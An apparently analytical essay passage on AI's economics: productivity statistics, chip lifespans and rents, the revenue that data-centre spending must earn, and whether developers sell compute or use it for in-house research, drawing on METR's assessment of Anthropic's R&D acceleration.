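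In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the gains had begun to appear in national figures. He estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. Output had stayed strong while official revisions lowered the number of new jobs, so each worker must have been producing more. His estimate relied partly on a fourth-quarter forecast that proved too optimistic.

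The entrepreneur Stephen Messer, whose company sells AI, took the opposite view eight months later. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (2026), he writes that the productivity statistics "show almost nothing" and compares the situation to the one Solow described in 1987. He expects a productivity surge to take five to eight years, about half as long as it took with computers, once companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs. His article gives no productivity figures, but it cites a Census Bureau working paper that found a J-curve among early industrial users of AI, whose productivity fell before it rose.

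Messer also warns that the AI boom can raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive. The largest cloud companies spent more than $300 billion on data centres, chips and power in 2025, which is about 1% of American GDP. Building a data centre counts as output even if its chips never do useful work. But much of the equipment is imported, and GDP excludes imports, so GDP rises by less than the companies spend.

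AI's direct effect should still have been too small to see. If AI did 1.4% of the country's work in mid-2026 and lowered its cost by 36%, as in the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the same calculation they use gives

*0.6 × 0.014 × 0.45 = 0.4%*

That averages about 0.1 percentage points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT came out. Productivity growth often changes by ten times as much from year to year because of recessions, recoveries and data revisions. So direct use of AI probably explains very little of the jump Brynjolfsson estimated, and the lack of a clear surge is only weak evidence about how good the systems are.

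The figures will become more informative if AI use keeps growing. In the middle scenario, AI raises productivity by 3.1% by the start of 2030, which adds somewhat less than one percentage point a year to growth. An increase that large would be noticeable within a few years, as it was in the late 1990s.

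## What a delay does to the return on the investment

A human-level system could make the world much richer and still lose money for its investors. Competition passes much of the gain to users, and the chips age while their owners wait for customers. Money that arrives late is also worth less, because investors could have earned a return on it elsewhere in the meantime.

### A two-year wait

Suppose an investor spends $100 on chips that earn $30 a year, after running costs, for five years. The investor could earn 10% a year elsewhere, so

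*value today = income ÷ 1.1^(years until it arrives)*

The first $30 arrives after a year and is worth $27.27 today, while the fifth is worth $18.63. All five are worth $114, so the investor comes out $14 ahead. If customers arrive two years late and the chips still expire at the end of year five, only the last three payments remain, worth $62 today. Even without discounting, those payments total $90, so the investor never gets the $100 back.

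Users may still do very well. If the work is worth $60 a year more to them than they pay for it, their gains are worth $123 today, even with the delay. With the investor's $62, the total is $185 from chips that cost $100, so the project was well worth doing even though the investor lost $38.

| What happens | Investor's income, valued today |
|---|---|
| Customers arrive at once | $114 |
| Customers arrive one year late | $86 |
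| Customers arrive two years late | $62 |
| Two years late, but the chips last seven years | $94 |
| Two years late, but the chips last eight years | $108 |
| Two years late, but the chips then earn $50 a year | $103 |
| Two years late, but other work earns $15 a year in the meantime | $88 |

Most of the loss comes from the chips expiring. If they lasted seven years, the investor would collect all five payments, and the wait alone would cost $20. The early expiry costs another $32. The investor can reduce the loss by serving other customers, since chips bought for a human-level system can run today's models until it arrives.

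### How long chips keep earning

The big cloud companies spread the cost of their chips over five or six years. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that the chips would be obsolete in two or three years, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. Fortune (2025) reports his estimate that large technology companies would understate this cost by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. If he were right, the chips in the example might last only three years and would then be worth $75 even if customers arrived at once.

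Rents in 2026 were mostly evidence against his view. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent for NVIDIA's H100, a chip more than three years old, rose on one-year contracts from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed old contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier. On another measure, the H100's rent reached $3.28 in September, up 22% in a month, though still only half the rent of the newer B200 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*).

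Even the A100, which came out in 2020, was still in demand in 2026. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a study by Ornn, which sells chip-price data, finds that customers were renting 90% of available A100s in September 2026, up from 74% in March, while the price rose 20%. The A100 could run one efficient open-weight model more cheaply than the H100. Ornn's analysts put the five-year rent at 80% of the one-month rent for the A100 but only 54% for the B200, so they expected the newest chips to lose much more of their earning power.

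Older chips eventually lose value, even during a shortage. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median advertised rent for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, although the mix of chips on offer changed. Resale prices have fallen much further. By March 2026, an A100 had lost 84% of its original price and the V100, from 2018, more than 99%, according to *DumpsterCluster* (2026).

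A chip can sell for little and still earn a good rent, because a buyer also needs a building, power and cooling to run it. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that few buyers have these to spare, and that resale prices don't support a life of five or six years. It also predicts that H100s will become uneconomic in data centres with limited power once newer chips are plentiful. If a new chip does three times as much work per watt, the electricity used by an old one could earn more running a new one, even if someone would still rent the old one. In 2026 there weren't enough new chips to make data centres choose between the two.

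The 2026 evidence therefore supports a chip life of at least five years while chips are scarce. But chips were scarce in 2026 because customers had arrived, so the evidence gives little reassurance about a delay. If customers for a human-level system came two years late, data-centre owners would have spare chips and rents would probably fall. The longer lives and higher rents that rescue the investor in the table are therefore least likely if there is a delay.

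The assumed life of a chip can also determine whether the industry appears profitable. Blockworks reports Azhar's estimate that AI computing outside China earned $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion in depreciation, the share of past investment that companies counted as a cost that quarter. That leaves $4 billion for electricity, staff and interest. If companies had spread all of that investment over six years but the equipment lasted only three, depreciation should have been $42 billion, and the industry would be losing money.

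### What the spending has to earn

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their latest forecasts for the whole year total $720 to $740 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The research firm TrendForce forecasts that a wider group of nine American and Chinese companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

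Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If everything in it lasts five years and investors want a 10% annual return, it has to bring in about $10.9 billion a year. Applying the same ratio to all of the nine companies' spending gives the revenue they would need.

| Investment | Revenue needed per year, for five years | Revenue needed per year if customers are two years late |
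|---|---|---|
| One gigawatt, $38 billion | $10.9 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Nine companies in 2026, $957 billion | $275 billion | $490 billion |
| Nine companies in 2027, $1.5 trillion | $430 billion | $765 billion |

To earn the required return on the two years of investment, data centre owners need about $705 billion a year in revenue if customers arrive at once. Customers now spend roughly $200 billion a year on AI, and only part of that reaches the owners. Anthropic, for instance, spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, about three-fifths of its $17 billion revenue. If the same share of all customers' spending reached the owners, customers would have to spend about $1.2 trillion a year to provide the $705 billion. That happens to be what 12 million worker-equivalents, the central estimate for an early human-level system, would bring in at $50 an hour.

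The true requirement is probably lower. Only $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter went to its cloud business, and Meta not only sells AI but also uses it to sell more advertising. Buildings also last longer than chips. About 35% of Google's spending on computing infrastructure goes on data centres, which Google expects to last 7 to 40 years. If 35% of the cost went on buildings that last 20 years, the requirement would be about $9 billion a year per gigawatt instead of $10.9 billion.

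Still, the companies have less room for a delay than they had a year ago. Fitzgerald calculates that the cash the four American companies had left after investment fell by 70%, to $62 billion over twelve months. Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Meta told investors that its AI system Muse would become profitable only after it became much cheaper to run, which Meta expected within a year.

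A delay wouldn't hurt every investor equally. SemiAnalysis explains that AI developers often sign four- or five-year contracts for new data centres, which the owners use to borrow the money for construction. If users come late, the developer still owes the rent. The owner loses money only if the developer can't pay, but gives up most of the benefit if rents rise.

### Who keeps the gains

In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says that a megawatt of compute usually costs $10 to $15 million a year, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. OpenAI lost money on each sale when it served GPT-4 on older chips.

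Some chip owners already earn a share of this money. SpaceX had built data centres without signing up customers first, so it could sell compute to Anthropic and Google for $25 to $40 million per megawatt. At $40 million, it would recover Epoch AI's estimate of the building cost in about a year. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds a similar payback time using the short-term rents that cloud companies advertised in October 2025. At the usual $10 to $15 million, payback takes about three to four years, not counting interest. Dylan Patel expects most compute to keep selling for less than $20 million per megawatt until the end of 2027, because lenders usually want a customer signed before construction begins.

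He thinks users still get most of the value. He points to Meta, which may earn far more from better advertising software than Anthropic earns from Meta, though he gives no figures for either. If so, investors could gain more by owning companies that use AI well than by owning companies that make it.

Developers also have little time to profit from each model. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, where customers can easily switch models. A leading model lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Rivals' newer models took about four-fifths of the lost share. Developers rarely cut the price of an old model, but the price of a given quality of output still fell by about 70% a year, mostly because better models arrived.

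The market grew so fast that these losses were easy to miss. Spending on OpenRouter rose about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year, so a model still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than before. If the market had not grown, its revenue would have fallen as sharply as its share did. A delay in adoption is therefore even worse for a model than for a chip. By the time a hospital has spent a year approving a model, most other buyers may have switched to another one.

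OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than large companies with negotiated contracts, so Zhang and colleagues probably overstate how fast such companies switch. Developers also carry some of what they learned into their next models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this ability loses 40 to 50% of its value a year, much less than the model itself loses.

### Using the best system in-house

A developer with a human-level system could use it for AI research instead of selling access to it. Suppose one gigawatt of computing could bring in $50 billion a year from customers, and the developer's next model would add $10 billion a month to its profits. If a year of research on that gigawatt brings the next model forward by six months, the research is worth $60 billion, which is more than customers would pay. If it brings the model forward by only three months, the research is worth $30 billion,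 and selling access is the better choice.

Dylan Patel believes developers are already moving compute from customers to research. He expects the share that serves customers, which he puts at around 40%, to keep falling even as the potential revenue from each megawatt rises. Dwarkesh Patel calculated that if a gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, a developer with 20 gigawatts would give up $200 billion a year in sales by moving another tenth of its compute to research.

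The evidence that compute is shifting to research is indirect. Dylan Patel argues that Anthropic adds more compute every month but no longer adds revenue as fast as it did early in 2026, so more of the new compute must be going to research. Price cuts or stronger competition could also explain the slower revenue growth.

There is better evidence that AI has become valuable in research. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees at Anthropic, and found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

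The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

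Doubling the pace of progress would require AI to make researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive (the square of two to three). She raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain, but programmers in METR's earlier experiment badly misjudged how much AI had helped them.

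Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's figure of 80%. He uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*progress in software ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

If AI makes labour four times as productive, each hour of research compute produces about 2.1 times as much progress. Anthropic would then have a strong reason to buy more research compute or divert some from serving customers. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the contribution of the extra compute is counted separately. His argument weakens METR's estimate of AI's direct contribution, but it gives an economic reason for the shift that Dylan Patel describes.

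This early value is hard to see from outside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The sustained acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. A human-level system that was likewise used before release could produce better successors for months before it added to revenue.

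### Why developers would still sell access

According to Dylan Patel's figures, a developer that spends $10 on compute for customers can earn as much as $50 and spend the difference on training. A developer that stopped serving customers would have to raise that money from investors, who would probably want evidence that customers valued its models. It would also struggle to outbid rivals for new chips. Patel makes this point about models that developers hold back for safety or regulatory reasons, but it applies equally to models they keep for their own use.

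Extra research compute also becomes less useful as a developer adds more. In Greenblatt's model, doubling research compute speeds up progress by only 37% if labour stays the same. So even a developer that valued research very highly would want to sell some access, until another hour of compute was worth as much in research as it would sell for.

Waiting also has a cost, because a rival might release something just as good. If the system would have had no competition for six months, a developer that kept it in-house for that time would give up the system's most profitable period. This cost would be small only if the research put the developer so far ahead that its next model had no serious competitor.

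Many developers would probably compromise by selling an older or cheaper model and keeping the newest for research. Dylan Patel suggests that a company's internal model could be six months ahead of anything on sale. The two-year deadline for an immediate payoff runs from the first sale, so those six months wouldn't count toward it, but the developer would be paying for its chips during that time.
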